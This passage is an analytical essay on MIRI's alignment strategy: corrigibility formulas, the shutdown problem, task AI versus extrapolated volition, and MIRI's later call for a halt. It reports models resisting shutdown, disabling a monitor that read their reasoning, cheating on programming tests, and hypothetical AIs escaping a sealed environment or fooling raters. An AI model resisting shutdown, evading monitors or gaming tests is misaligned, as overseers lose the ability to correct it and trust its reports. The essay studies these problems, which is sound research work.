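Suppose the AI builds a helper robot to hold the paint sprayer. Including a receiver that makes the helper stop when somebody presses the button lowers the AI's score by 0.1 points. The programmers therefore deduct 100 points if they press the button and the helper keeps going. Without the receiver, the AI expects 10 points if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it loses 100 points but the correction adds 110, so it still ends up with 10. With the receiver, it gets 9.9 either way, so it leaves the receiver out. A larger deduction would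 make no difference because the correction cancels all of it.

Utility indifference also gives the AI a strange way to avoid bad luck. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it just watches. If the AI builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, its expected score rises to 10. This is because the correction gives the AI the score it would expect with the button unpressed, and the button now stays unpressed only on heads. A more powerful AI might arrange to have itself shut down after any bad outcome.

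They rejected simpler remedies as well. If the programmers add a penalty for deception, the AI still has a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the programmers' definition doesn't cover. They compared this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. Making the AI uncertain about its goal doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that is supposed to satisfy people but doesn't know how may test whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people.

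Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that MIRI had "tried and failed" to find a coherent formula for an AI that would let itself be shut down without trying to cause the shutdown. A small group's failure to find a formula is fairly weak evidence that none exists, and he did not claim that none does. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

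### Attempts from 2025 and 2026

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, has perhaps come closest to the missing formula. He first lets the AI refuse a shutdown, or any other change to its goal, at no cost. It then has no reason to spend anything on disabling the button. Next, he scores each action by what it would achieve if the AI refused, whether or not it really does, and adds a small bonus for accepting:

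$$R(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

Here $Q(s, a_0)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ while refusing, $\delta$ is the bonus, and $i$ is 1 if the AI accepts and 0 if it refuses. In the car example with a bonus of 0.1, the AI gets 10 points for painting the car and refusing to shut down, 9.1 for disabling the button first and then accepting, and 10.1 for painting straight away and accepting. It therefore paints straight away and accepts. Because the AI maximizes only the score for its present action, it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

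Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal that does not value the AI's survival, and that the AI performs just as well as before until somebody asks for a change. He also gave three language models programming tests they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if they planned to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt gave them the corrigible version of the goal, this fell to 1 per cent. They still tried to cheat in about 92 per cent of cases but let the monitor catch them. Hudson intended this result, but it also shows that a corrigible AI can behave badly, and he warns that it could do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it.

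His answer to the helper robot problem is less complete. He penalizes the AI for creating helpers that aren't corrigible, but he assumes people already know which actions would create them, so the penalty wouldn't cover a method nobody had thought of.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, starts from the problem that two equal values are a "knife edge", since any small improvement on one side tips the balance. He would train an AI to have preferences only between lives of the same length. It would prefer an hour in which it makes ten paperclips to an hour in which it makes five, but it would have no preference between an hour with five paperclips and a day with a thousand, so it would choose between those at random. Thornley compares this to a person who can't choose between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still can't after someone adds chocolate chips to the mint.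 Such an AI won't give anything up to postpone its shutdown, even if all it wants is paperclips.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained two language models this way and then let them pay to influence when they would be shut down. Their average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for the other. This is progress, but an AI that interferes with its shutdown nearly a third of the time is far from safe enough for a first critical try. The method also covers only shutdown, not other corrections.

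Thornley's training method may also make an AI less useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a game in which an AI collects coins for two moves, or for five if it first presses a button. An AI trained this way chooses the short game half the time, no matter how many coins it could collect in the long one.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every setting where, among other things, the AI can tamper with its own reward. He replaces the single reward with five separate scores in a strict order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the job. No gain on the job can make up for failing to defer. Any helpers inherit the same five scores. (Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility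 the AI's only goal.)

If the AI learns these scores imperfectly, Nayebi can still put a limit on its chance of failure, but the limit gets weaker as the task gets longer. When each round counts 1 per cent less than the one before, his formula multiplies the errors by about 170 over 100 rounds and by about 2.3 million over 1,000. A pivotal act could easily take more than 1,000 steps, so the limit would be of little use unless the errors were extremely small.

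Nayebi concludes that the remaining work is the standard machine-learning problem of getting enough data and making what the AI learns hold up in new situations. Yudkowsky thinks much of the danger lies in that problem, because people have to train the AI where its mistakes don't kill anyone, and its good behaviour then has to continue where its mistakes could kill everyone. Hudson and Thornley face the same difficulty. Together with Nayebi, they have supplied much of the mathematics that MIRI lacked in 2015, but they haven't shown that training would reliably produce a very capable AI that fits that mathematics.

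*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes a different use for an AI that wants to be shut down. Its makers put it in a sealed environment and place its shutdown button outside. If it becomes able to escape, it gets out and presses the button, which warns them to stop building stronger AIs. The plan works only if the makers have foreseen every dangerous ability, the AI's abilities don't jump suddenly, and people heed the warning. Yudkowsky expects such jumps. Even if the alarm worked, it would not provide an AI that could perform a pivotal act.

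### Whether corrigibility is really so unnatural

Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments show that shutdown is such a hard problem. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep working but still prefer to stop when asked, especially if it takes the request as a sign that something terrible is about to happen. It would have to care very little about what people want to ignore an urgent warning, and Thorstad thinks anyone who assumes this needs to argue for it. Yudkowsky does argue for it, since much of his list is about why nobody knows how to make an AI care about anything in particular. So his case that shutdown is hard depends on the rest of the list.

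Experiments have not settled the matter. Thorstad discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models, partway through a series of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When instructed to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2 per cent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Newer models have since replaced all three, and none of the three could have done serious harm.

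Yudkowsky expects that an AI will think of many of the reasons for resisting only once it is much more intelligent. He may be right, but his view is hard to test, because a good result from any model that is safe to experiment on is weak evidence against it. Christiano takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that training an AI to defer to people, and penalizing it for avoiding shutdown, could make it stably corrigible, so that it tends to correct its own lapses. *The Veto Variable* (2026) leans against Christiano's view but acknowledges that no result yet decides between the two.

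### Why a weaker AI would not be enough

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI ruin* that if a powerful AI is too hard to control, building a weaker one won't solve the problem. A sponge is very safe too, he writes, but it won't stop Facebook AI Research (now part of Meta) from destroying the world six months later. He thinks any pivotal act powerful enough to stop every other project would be too hard for an AI that is safe only because it is weak.

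He reasons that if an act needed no more than human ability, people could do it now. They can't, because similarly capable people don't want to be stopped. They would therefore need an AI that can work out things they can't, and such an AI wouldn't be weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. Using a weaker AI such as GPT-4 to post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter might improve public debate, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

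Yudkowsky also did not think people could make a powerful AI safe by checking its plan first. If they could foresee all the plan's effects, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. Someone from the thirteenth century could study an air conditioner's design and still not know why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physics they have never heard of. In 2016, Yudkowsky had counted the chance to inspect plans among the advantages of a task AI, but he now thought that inspection could not make any pivotal act safe.

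The list also casts doubt on MIRI's 2017 hope of an AI with only the abilities it needs. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skills. The builders could try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but then they would be relying on its obedience again. An AI also couldn't learn to burn all GPUs by trying and failing a thousand times, because people would notice.

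The weakest step in the argument is concluding that no weak pivotal act exists because nobody has found one. Some tasks are beyond people only because they need too much work, and a large number of AIs of roughly human ability might do them without any insight that people lack. Yudkowsky would probably answer that getting this much work from AIs is itself dangerous. The argument also depends on the political situation staying the same. If governments agreed to stop AI development and could enforce the agreement, nobody would need an AI to stop it.

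### What this did to the postponement

Yudkowsky still ranked corrigible AI ahead of CEV, as he had in 2016, but he no longer thought that people were on course to achieve either. The plan had been to postpone CEV until a task AI had made the world safe, so if nobody could build the task AI, CEV might be postponed forever.

Point 24 is about what people can teach an AI on their "first try". Yudkowsky does not argue there that humanity's extrapolated wishes would be the wrong thing to aim for, so the point does not amount to abandoning CEV. But he did not repeat his earlier suggestion that people agree on CEV for a second AI, so the list is better evidence that he still thought CEV too hard than that he still planned for it.

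He had also come to ask very little of the first AI. He would accept one that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. At this stage he asked only for some survivors who could still have a good long-run future.

Yudkowsky also no longer had anyone in mind to do the work. In 2017 he had thought that a successful project would probably have to trust him or Soares. In 2022 he wrote that worlds that survive have plans, and that key people in them take responsibility for finding the flaws. He did not see this happening on Earth. He thought that an agreement among the leading developers to hold back would only delay the danger, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. His 2022 list mentioned such a halt as an exception and did not propose it, but MIRI now wants one.

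## The case for going straight to extrapolated volition, and MIRI's answer

By 2022 Yudkowsky expected people to fail at both a task AI and CEV, and he favored the task AI only because he thought CEV was even less likely to work. Some readers doubted that CEV was the less likely of the two, and Mitchell Porter and Vanessa Kosoy argued about it with Yudkowsky and Bensinger in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which MIRI's staff released that May.

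Porter had assumed that CEV was still at the core of MIRI's strategy. Bensinger told him that MIRI's research wasn't about CEV at all, because people had to get through the acute risk period first. But he also expected that, if the future went well, humanity would "eventually build an AGI system that does something vaguely CEV-like". He described his goal as "an awesome, eudaimonistic long-run future", roughly one in which everybody flourishes, and predicted that reaching it would take an AGI "fully aligned with human values".

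This is direct evidence that CEV, or something close to it, was still the endpoint in 2022. Bensinger noted that Yudkowsky and Soares had not reviewed his comments, so they are strictly evidence of his own view. But Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that there is ultimately a truth about what people want, and that CEV was his "lengthy informal attempt" at stating it. The two sides wanted much the same outcome but disagreed about how to reach it.

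### Porter's plan

Porter wanted researchers to finish the theory of CEV before AGI arrived and spread it widely, so that whoever built AGI first would already know what to do with it. This would avoid a weakness in MIRI's 2017 chain of steps, which depended on an unusually careful project getting well ahead of all the others. Under Porter's plan, a less careful project might be enough, as long as it was willing and able to follow the theory.

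Porter also objected to the stable period. In his view, the first group with a task AI would take over the world, set up a benevolent interim government, and keep AGI from everyone else until it had worked out CEV. Yudkowsky gave his example of melting GPUs, but Porter answered that this wouldn't work forever, because people can compute in other ways. The group would have to keep intervening, and it would often be tempted to use its AI for something else. Even if the UN Security Council were in charge, it would become a kind of world government before anyone had settled what such a government should do, and Porter pointed out that CEV is meant to settle that question.

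He admitted that both plans were utopian. MIRI's required flawed people to control a superintelligence for years without a serious mistake, while his required them to work out how to use one safely before it existed. He thought the world was already as stable as it would ever be, so he saw no reason to wait.

Bensinger asked Porter when he expected AGI. Bensinger could imagine supporting Porter's plan if he were confident that AGI was more than 200 years away, but he thought it might be 8 or 25 years away. Porter expected AGI very soon. He still favored his plan because he didn't accept that CEV would take decades, an estimate he called "just a guess". He thought AI would speed up the work and that June Ku had already made a promising start.

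### Ku's scheme

Ku, a programmer who had also spent time in academic philosophy, tried to turn the question of what an AI should value into an engineering problem. Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces a computer program that would calculate an ethical goal for an AI. The program assumes unlimited computing power and a complete model of the world and the adult human brains in it.

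It begins by working out what each brain believes and wants. To do this, it looks for a decision algorithm (roughly, a set of beliefs and preferences with rules for acting on them) that matches what the brain physically does. Ku gives the main requirement in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. Suppose $s$ is the state of Anna's brain, $B$ is what her brain does next, $D$ is the next step of the algorithm, and $f$ translates brain states into beliefs and preferences. In simplified form, the translation has to satisfy

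$$f(B(s)) = D(f(s))$$

The AI should get the same decision whether it lets Anna's brain run for a moment and then translates the result, or translates first and then runs the algorithm. More than one translation might pass this test. Ku prefers the one that describes the brain most compactly, explains as much as possible, and makes Anna's beliefs and choices coherent.

The program then works out what each person would value by their own standards. People have preferences about what to do, and also about what to value and how to decide. Yudkowsky's campaigner against green shoes, for example, might believe that nobody should campaign out of spite. The AI simulates many ways his life could continue. If he learns about his own bitterness in one of them and gives up the campaign, that version counts for a lot, because he changed his mind by following his own standard. Versions in which he just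 gets angrier because his friends are angry, or turns into practically a different person, count for less.

Finally, the program restates everyone's values as preferences about events in the world, so that it can compare them, and combines them into one ranking. Ku likens this to finding a centre of gravity.

Ku's proposal is much more definite than the 2004 paper. Yudkowsky had worried that nobody could write down the difference between learning something and being manipulated, and Ku lets each person's own standards decide which is which. One reader asked how the AI would recognise a distortion of someone's values, since what is a bias in one person may be a matter of taste in another. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from following the person's higher-order standards. This rule is clear, but it relies on people having such standards and on the AI finding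 the right ones.

Another reader noticed that the program only ranked outcomes. If Anna prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, you can't tell from the ranking whether she would rather have coffee for certain or a coin toss between tea and water. An AI has to make choices like this whenever it is unsure what its actions will lead to. Ku agreed, and planned to have the program rank gambles as well as outcomes. The flaw was probably easy to fix, but it remained until someone else read the scheme, which supports Porter's view that more people should be working on it. He complained in 2022 that he couldn't see anyone refining it.

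The larger problem is putting the scheme into practice. Ku thought nearly all of it was computable in principle, but that it might take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. The program considers how a brain would respond to every possible input, and just 300 yes-or-no inputs have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A usable version would have to approximate, which could bring back the mistakes that the exact definition rules out. Ku had also written automated tests for only about 42 per cent of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one.

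Ku's scheme also needs brain models, which no one has. Ku thought whole-brain emulations would probably be enough, but scanning brains and running them is one of the jobs MIRI had in mind for a task AI. So people might need a task AI before they could use Ku's scheme, which is a reason to build the task AI first, as MIRI proposed.

### Kosoy's argument that CEV may be simpler

Strawberry alignment is MIRI's name for the ability to have a powerful AI do one hard, bounded job safely. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, and they have to be identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level. Bensinger thought a pivotal act would be a similar kind of task and about as difficult.

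Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, suspected that this might be harder than CEV. People want the strawberries on the plate without undesirable side effects, and what counts as undesirable depends on a large part of what people care about. An agent's utility function, which scores every outcome by how much the agent wants it, seemed to her a more natural concept. She expected it to have a fairly short mathematical definition that would apply to a human, an alien or a machine.

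If she is right, CEV may be formally simpler than it seems, which is one of Yudkowsky's two conditions for a good first target.

She explains how an AI might find a utility function in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The difficulty is that any behavior fits some goal perfectly. If Anna falls down the stairs, an AI could conclude that she wanted to fall down the stairs in exactly that way. Kosoy's remedy is to give a possible goal credit for how well Anna's behavior achieves it, and to subtract the length of its description. (She also counts the description of Anna's starting assumptions about the world, which this example leaves out.)

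Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 100 bits of information to describe everything Anna does when she has guests. The goal "do exactly what Anna did" earns all 100 bits of credit but takes 100 bits to state, so it scores 0. "Give each guest a drink they like" might earn only 60 bits, because she sometimes makes mistakes. But it takes 15 bits to state, so it scores 45 and the AI chooses it.

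This would let an AI infer a sensible goal from imperfect behavior, but Kosoy had not shown that only one goal would fit the behavior best. She conjectured that if two goals both explain the behavior of an ideal agent, they are equivalent in a certain technical sense. A later note in the article marks the original conjecture as false, though other versions may be true. People are also far from ideal agents. As Kosoy acknowledges, the AI could infer a goal almost perfectly only from an agent that already pursued it perfectly, and such an agent would not need the AI's help. For anyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability.

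Yudkowsky replied to Kosoy that CEV would be unnecessary if humans had a utility function and people knew what it was. Kosoy doesn't think human irrationality shows that humans lack one. People often change their behavior when they learn that it is irrational, so she treats much irrationality as error or limited thinking power rather than part of what they want. She also compares a person's values to the sun's center of mass, which astronomers can use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

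Yudkowsky also raised his usual objection to training an AI at a safe level of intelligence and then relying on it at a dangerous one. He added that the AI couldn't use any observation to settle whether it was right about what people want, because it could fool the people who rate its answers or take those people apart.

Kosoy's AI would infer people's goals without relying on ratings. It would regard people as programs that the universe was running before anyone switched the AI on, and infer their goals from those programs. Taking people apart later wouldn't change which programs had already run. In the 2023 version, the AI finds all the agents in each hypothesis about the world and identifies its user among them, for example as the agent who can see its screen and whom it can see through a camera. It then infers the user's goal from the user's past and pursues it. Because it looks only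 at the past, it has no incentive to change what the user wants.

This is a good answer to the worry about fooling people, if anyone can build such an AI. But the proposal is for one user, and Kosoy leaves extending it to groups as "an exercise to the reader". That extension is a large part of the problem for CEV, because the AI has to combine the wishes of billions of people who disagree. In 2023 she called the proposal informal and said most of the work was still ahead. She had also warned in the 2022 discussion that people might not know how to connect her theory to an AGI built with deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI.

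### How narrow could a first task be?

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, partly agreed with Kosoy. He thought nobody could define low impact without a lot of information about which changes people care about. He also thought an AI with the right values would probably be somewhat corrigible anyway, because people want their AIs to accept correction.

Bensinger hoped to avoid the problem by limiting what the AI thinks about. It might consider only objects smaller than 10 micrometres, or only what happens inside a particular five cubic feet of space. An AI that never thought about people wouldn't need a definition of a harmful side effect on them. Wentworth answered that an AI that built nanotechnology in a one-metre cube and ignored everything outside the cube might give off as much waste heat as a nuclear weapon.

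Bensinger accepted this for an extremely intelligent AI, but he had in mind one that mostly reasoned about as well as a low-level Google engineer, with short bursts at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. People could seal off the cube, put it in Antarctica and watch for waste. Because the AI wouldn't be thinking about them, it wouldn't be trying to hide the waste or stop them from shutting it down. He had a hunch that being able to limit an AI's thoughts like this would get people more than 80 per cent of the way to saving the world. But he knew of no research that would lead to this ability, and Yudkowsky's example of the red and blue cars is a reason to doubt that an AI's abilities can be separated so neatly.

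Bensinger conceded to Kosoy that a task AI might not be easier in every respect, and even that corrigibility might turn out to be harder than CEV. His main argument was that he didn't think CEV could be ready in time, whereas a task AI might be. Without a task AI to prevent it, somebody else might destroy the world within a few months or years after people learned to build AGI, so CEV would have to be running by then. Kosoy hoped that researchers would do most of the work on alignment before anyone knew how to build AGI, leaving less to do afterward.

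He also thought that a hurried CEV could fail in worse ways. If people got it 95 per cent right, it might create enormous suffering, and even a tiny chance of that seemed terrifying to him. Kosoy agreed that this could happen but didn't think the chance was large. For example, the AI might notice that people want some pain to exist and badly misjudge how much. Wentworth pointed out that the outcome depends on what "95 per cent" means. An AI that is 5 per cent off about everything would do fairly well, but one that is wildly wrong about 5 per cent of situations could be disastrous.

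### Bensinger's answer to Porter

Bensinger thought people would need decades of experience with working AGIs before they could attempt CEV, because the early ones would have unforeseeable faults. They would also need the equivalent of centuries of progress on questions such as how brains represent morality. If he is right, Porter's plan can't work, because nobody can get that experience before AGI exists. His estimate is hard to check, but Ku's scheme gives it some support, because the scheme depends on a detailed understanding of brains that nobody has yet.

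After a successful first task, people could finish CEV and run it soon if it turned out to be easy, and they would have time to work on it if it turned out to be hard. Bensinger saw no reason to think this option would be harmful, even if Porter was right about CEV.

But the option comes with the moral hazard of a task AI, because the people who can choose to wait are the ones who control the AI. Bensinger acknowledged this hazard but thought facing it was better than giving up and dying.

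He replied to Porter's charge that MIRI's plan meant taking over the world by saying that an AI running CEV would take just as much control, and would only spend less time deciding where to steer. He thought rushing to CEV might look more like a takeover, especially if the people with a task AI would otherwise have held a long debate with the rest of the world about whether to run CEV, and which version.

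He was right about the amount of control, but Porter also worried about who would hold it. MIRI's plan would give a few people enormous power for years, and they could abuse it at any time. Under Porter's plan, a machine would take that power almost immediately, and a mistake in its goal could be permanent. The choice between the plans depends on how likely each is to succeed.

### Putting numbers on the choice

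If the only aim is to reach a working CEV, starting with a task is better when

$$P(\text{task succeeds}) \times P(\text{stability holds}) \times P(\text{CEV succeeds later}) > P(\text{CEV succeeds now})$$

All the numbers in this table are invented. Each probability on the left is conditional on the earlier steps having worked. The first row roughly follows MIRI's view, and the other rows change the numbers that Porter and Kosoy would dispute.

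| View | Task succeeds | Stability holds | CEV succeeds later | Task first | CEV now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.084 | 0.02 |
| Porter | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| Kosoy | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.05 |

In the first row, starting with a task will probably fail, but it is about four times as likely to succeed as going straight to CEV. Porter and Kosoy both give CEV a better chance of succeeding now. Porter also thinks the stable period probably won't last, while Kosoy doubts that people can specify the task safely. Either objection could reverse the result by itself. With the rest of the first row unchanged, going straight to CEV has the better chance if the chance of stability is below about 17 per cent, or if the chance of succeeding at the task is below about 5 per cent.

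Bensinger told Porter that anyone optimistic about rushing to CEV should be even more optimistic about strawberry alignment. In the table, this means that anyone who raises the last number should also raise the first. This is a fair reply to Porter, who never argued that the strawberry task was harder than CEV, but it doesn't work against Kosoy, who suspected that it was. It also doesn't address Porter's doubts about stability. Even if the task had a 50 per cent chance of success, a 10 per cent chance of stability would bring the total down to 0.03, still below his 0.05.

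The comparison leaves out how bad each kind of failure would be and other ways of surviving. Vladimir Nesov, another participant, thought that if things went well without a long delay, the most likely reason was that an AI trained on human language had turned out like a strange, very clever human. That AI might not reliably follow orders or run CEV, but it might not kill everyone either.

### How much AI can help

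In 2022 Porter expected AI to help with the theory of CEV by calculating, making deductions and taking part in discussions like the one he was having. He thought this wasn't "far off at all". AI systems can now prove difficult theorems, write long programs and discuss philosophy, so he was right about how soon they could contribute.

AIs can probably help most where somebody can check the answer. An AI could look for counterexamples to Kosoy's conjectures, write tests for the rest of Ku's procedures, or look for faster ways to approximate them. AIs are probably less helpful for judging whether Ku's definition of a distortion is right. An AI can produce many arguments for or against the definition, but there is no known correct answer to check them against, and an AI trained to please people may argue for whatever those people already believe.

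Bensinger agreed that AI would help, which is why he spoke of decades or centuries of work rather than thousands of years. He was counting time as the researchers would experience it, and uploads could do the same work in much less calendar time. But he thought people would first have to align the AI well enough to trust its advice. They could then use it to improve their alignment methods, which would let them use a more capable AI safely, and so on. He wasn't reassured by the idea of unaligned AIs producing plausible arguments about how to do CEV.

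Porter's plan also has several steps. Researchers have to finish the theory, somebody has to be able to build an AI that follows it, and whoever reaches AGI first has to choose to use it. With invented chances again, of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the plan's chance of success is 0.02, as in the first row of the table. If AI help doubled the chance of finishing the theory, the total would rise to 0.04, still less than half of the 0.084 for building a task AI first. If AI help made finishing the theory certain, the total would be 0.1, and Porter's plan would be slightly ahead. But the same AIs could also help people align a task AI or work out CEV afterwards, which would raise the 0.084 too. They might also bring AGI closer and leave less time for either plan.

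Bensinger would not have advised a researcher in 2022 to work on the abstract theory of CEV if they could work equally well on strawberry alignment, but he did think it worthwhile for at least some people to try to prove him wrong. Trying now would take fewer researchers away from other work, because a few people could have AIs test and repair Ku's scheme.

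## 2022 to 2026: is extrapolated volition still the endpoint, and who would carry it out?

In his 2022 essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares wants whoever performs a pivotal act to hand the decision about the long-run future to "some healthy process" in which people's moral views can still change. He doesn't specify the process, and he deliberately leaves CEV out of the essay.

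Soares doesn't want anyone's present opinions to become permanent, including those of humanity as a whole. He asks readers to imagine the Romans had been able to lock in their morals 2,000 years ago. He doesn't think an immediate, binding vote of all humanity would work either, because it would make one generation's opinions permanent.

Yudkowsky had designed CEV to avoid the same mistake, but Soares explains that many people hear the name as one more political opinion, as if he were adding a faction for technologists to those already competing. He expects that anyone who seriously asks what a small group should do with so much power will end up reinventing some of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas.

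Soares guesses in a footnote that an AI running CEV on him alone would do nearly the same as one running it on everybody, because his extrapolated self would probably choose to run humanity's CEV. That may be true of Soares, but it is less likely to be true of a developer who wanted to rule, so the choice of developer could still matter.

Soares is fairly optimistic about what happens once the danger has passed. People could take as long as they needed, and he thinks a team able to align an AI would probably also be willing to give up its power over the future. Even if the two are correlated, that offers little protection, because a single competent and ambitious team could cause the harm.

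### Whether any process is neutral

One reader answered that no process is neutral. The reader compared people's moral views to train lines that share a track as far as West Oakland and can then continue in several directions. The shared track doesn't show which direction is right. Whoever picks a method of extrapolating people's wishes must judge it by some standard, and that standard is itself one of their preferences. The reader joked that the galaxy might end up being run according to the preferences of Mechanical Turkers, who are paid a few cents per task to do small jobs online.

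A defender of Soares compared morality to the rules of chess, arguing that two people can disagree about the rules and still be talking about the same game, so one of them can be wrong. The defender expected people to converge on whether it is bad to enslave somebody but not on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and thought CEV could let each person choose their own flavor.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks people are too different to agree. But the reader was mainly worried about different ways of extrapolating the same people, and even if Anna and Ben converge, that doesn't settle which method to use on either of them. The reader didn't consider this a reason to give up, because several methods might be about equally good. It does mean that whoever implements CEV will have some influence on the result, so it matters who they are.

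### CEV by name, in the same year

Soares was less careful to avoid the term in another essay that October, which Bensinger helped him write. He quoted Yudkowsky's 2004 definition of CEV and used it to compare what humans and aliens might do with the universe.

In that 2022 essay, Soares, then MIRI's executive director, divided alignment into an "easy" problem and a "hard" one. The easy problem is to aim an AI at a task that stops other people from building dangerous AI. The hard problem is to aim an AI at anything at all, including open-ended goals that are difficult to define. Soares thought the main point of solving the easy problem was to give humanity time to solve the hard one, which repeats the earlier postponement.

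He also explained why people shouldn't stop at the easy problem. By his very rough odds, if humanity never built a superintelligence and never met hostile aliens or their AI, it would have only about one chance in seven of achieving at least 95 per cent of what the future could be worth. He thought a superintelligence would do much better, although it might only set up some guardrails and hand many of the choices back to people.

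A reader of that essay asked what CEV was for, since it doesn't seem to solve ethics. Someone, probably Bensinger, replied that it was a good informal way of pointing at what "good" and "valuable" mean. He said that even when arguing about the tax on luxury goods, he tries to estimate what his own CEV would think about fairness and compassion. He was happy to count all humans equally at the start, because their CEV could then choose a more sophisticated weighting.

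These are plain endorsements of an idea, not of a finished design. They are also the views of individuals, and MIRI as an organisation was about to change its plan for reaching the endpoint.

### From a task AI to a halt

In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that nobody had a plan for surviving superintelligence and that the rest of humanity should step in. He asked for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, enforced by an international agreement.

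MIRI adopted much the same goal that year. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained the change in a strategy update around the start of 2024. Until recently, MIRI had thought an international halt would be so difficult that it had much more hope of using an aligned AI to stop others from building dangerous ones. It then lost hope that anyone would find the technical solution in time, and found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had expected. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests, including Bourgon, how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

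Bourgon still thought a halt was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of looked worse. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, he wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to impose one later. His colleague Lisa Thiergart dissented in an added note because she thought MIRI was better suited to research than to a public campaign.

A halt would serve the same purpose as a pivotal act without requiring anyone to align an AI first. It would also avoid the temptation that comes with a task AI, because no small group would have a machine able to overpower everyone else. But a treaty would not upload researchers or invent nanotechnology, as a task AI might have. A halt would give people time, and they would still have to solve alignment themselves.

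MIRI wants the halt to last until humanity understands the relevant science drastically better and can keep the systems away from malicious or careless people. It doesn't want the halt to be permanent, and Bourgon wrote that he and his colleagues would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence.

He didn't mention CEV, but that is weak evidence about whether MIRI had abandoned it. He also wrote that MIRI's staff share a concern for the future and a loose set of intuitions, and that they don't want to build any more doctrine than that into the organisation, so MIRI may have no official position on CEV.

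### Smarter people after the halt

In a footnote to the update, Bourgon wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to pursue cognitive enhancement first, perhaps through uploading, and then have the smarter people work out alignment. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope about alignment research.

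Soares also thought regulators would find it very hard to judge when it had become safe to build a superintelligence. They could much more easily tell whether somebody had uploaded a brain or made a person more intelligent, and a mistake there would be far less dangerous.

Wei Dai had argued for something similar around 2011. By then, Yudkowsky had tentatively rejected enhancement as an alternative to building a Friendly AI.

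In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience for a halt. MIRI's communications team assembled an online supplement that answers readers' questions. The answers use "we" to mean Yudkowsky and Soares, so the supplement is evidence of their views as well as MIRI's.

MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 13* calls for a long global ban on advanced AI development and accepts that the time gained will be finite. MIRI's *Why would making humans smarter help?* names human enhancement as the most promising use of that time, though only one of several that people should look into.

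Their argument starts with the alchemists, who were sure they were learning to turn lead into gold. People should in principle be able to tell whether they know how to do this or only think they do, but the alchemists couldn't, and scientists today still defend failed theories for decades. A wrong theory usually does little harm because people can run another experiment, but after a mistake with a superintelligence they might not be alive to run one.

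The authors think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might catch themselves making excuses for a favourite idea. Such people would still make mistakes, but when they expected something to work, it would. The authors cite Einstein as evidence that this is possible, because he worked out general relativity from a few subtle hints, long before anyone could see clocks on satellites run at a different rate from clocks on the ground.

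This argument rests on very few cases. Einstein also spent much of his later life on a unified theory that didn't succeed, so judgement about one's own ideas may not improve with intelligence. MIRI grants that it is still very uncertain whether the plan would work.

The authors reject the obvious alternative of having AIs do the research, because an AI able to solve the problem would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check whether its solution was safe. An enhanced person would at least have the same kind of brain and emotions as everybody else. Enhanced people would not need to be superintelligent, only clever enough to design a superintelligence deliberately, whereas companies now grow their AI systems by training.

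In the proposal, a large number of enhanced researchers would work for years or decades. They aren't expected to win a race against AI companies, so the halt has to come first. People who dislike enhancement can still support the halt and argue about the rest later.

None of these answers mentions CEV, but MIRI's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* describes the future its authors want. It says that humanity should build a superintelligence someday, and that locking civilization into the values of 21st-century humans forever would be dystopian. They hope to plant the seeds of a good future and then step back, and they think people today are radically ill-equipped to choose those seeds.

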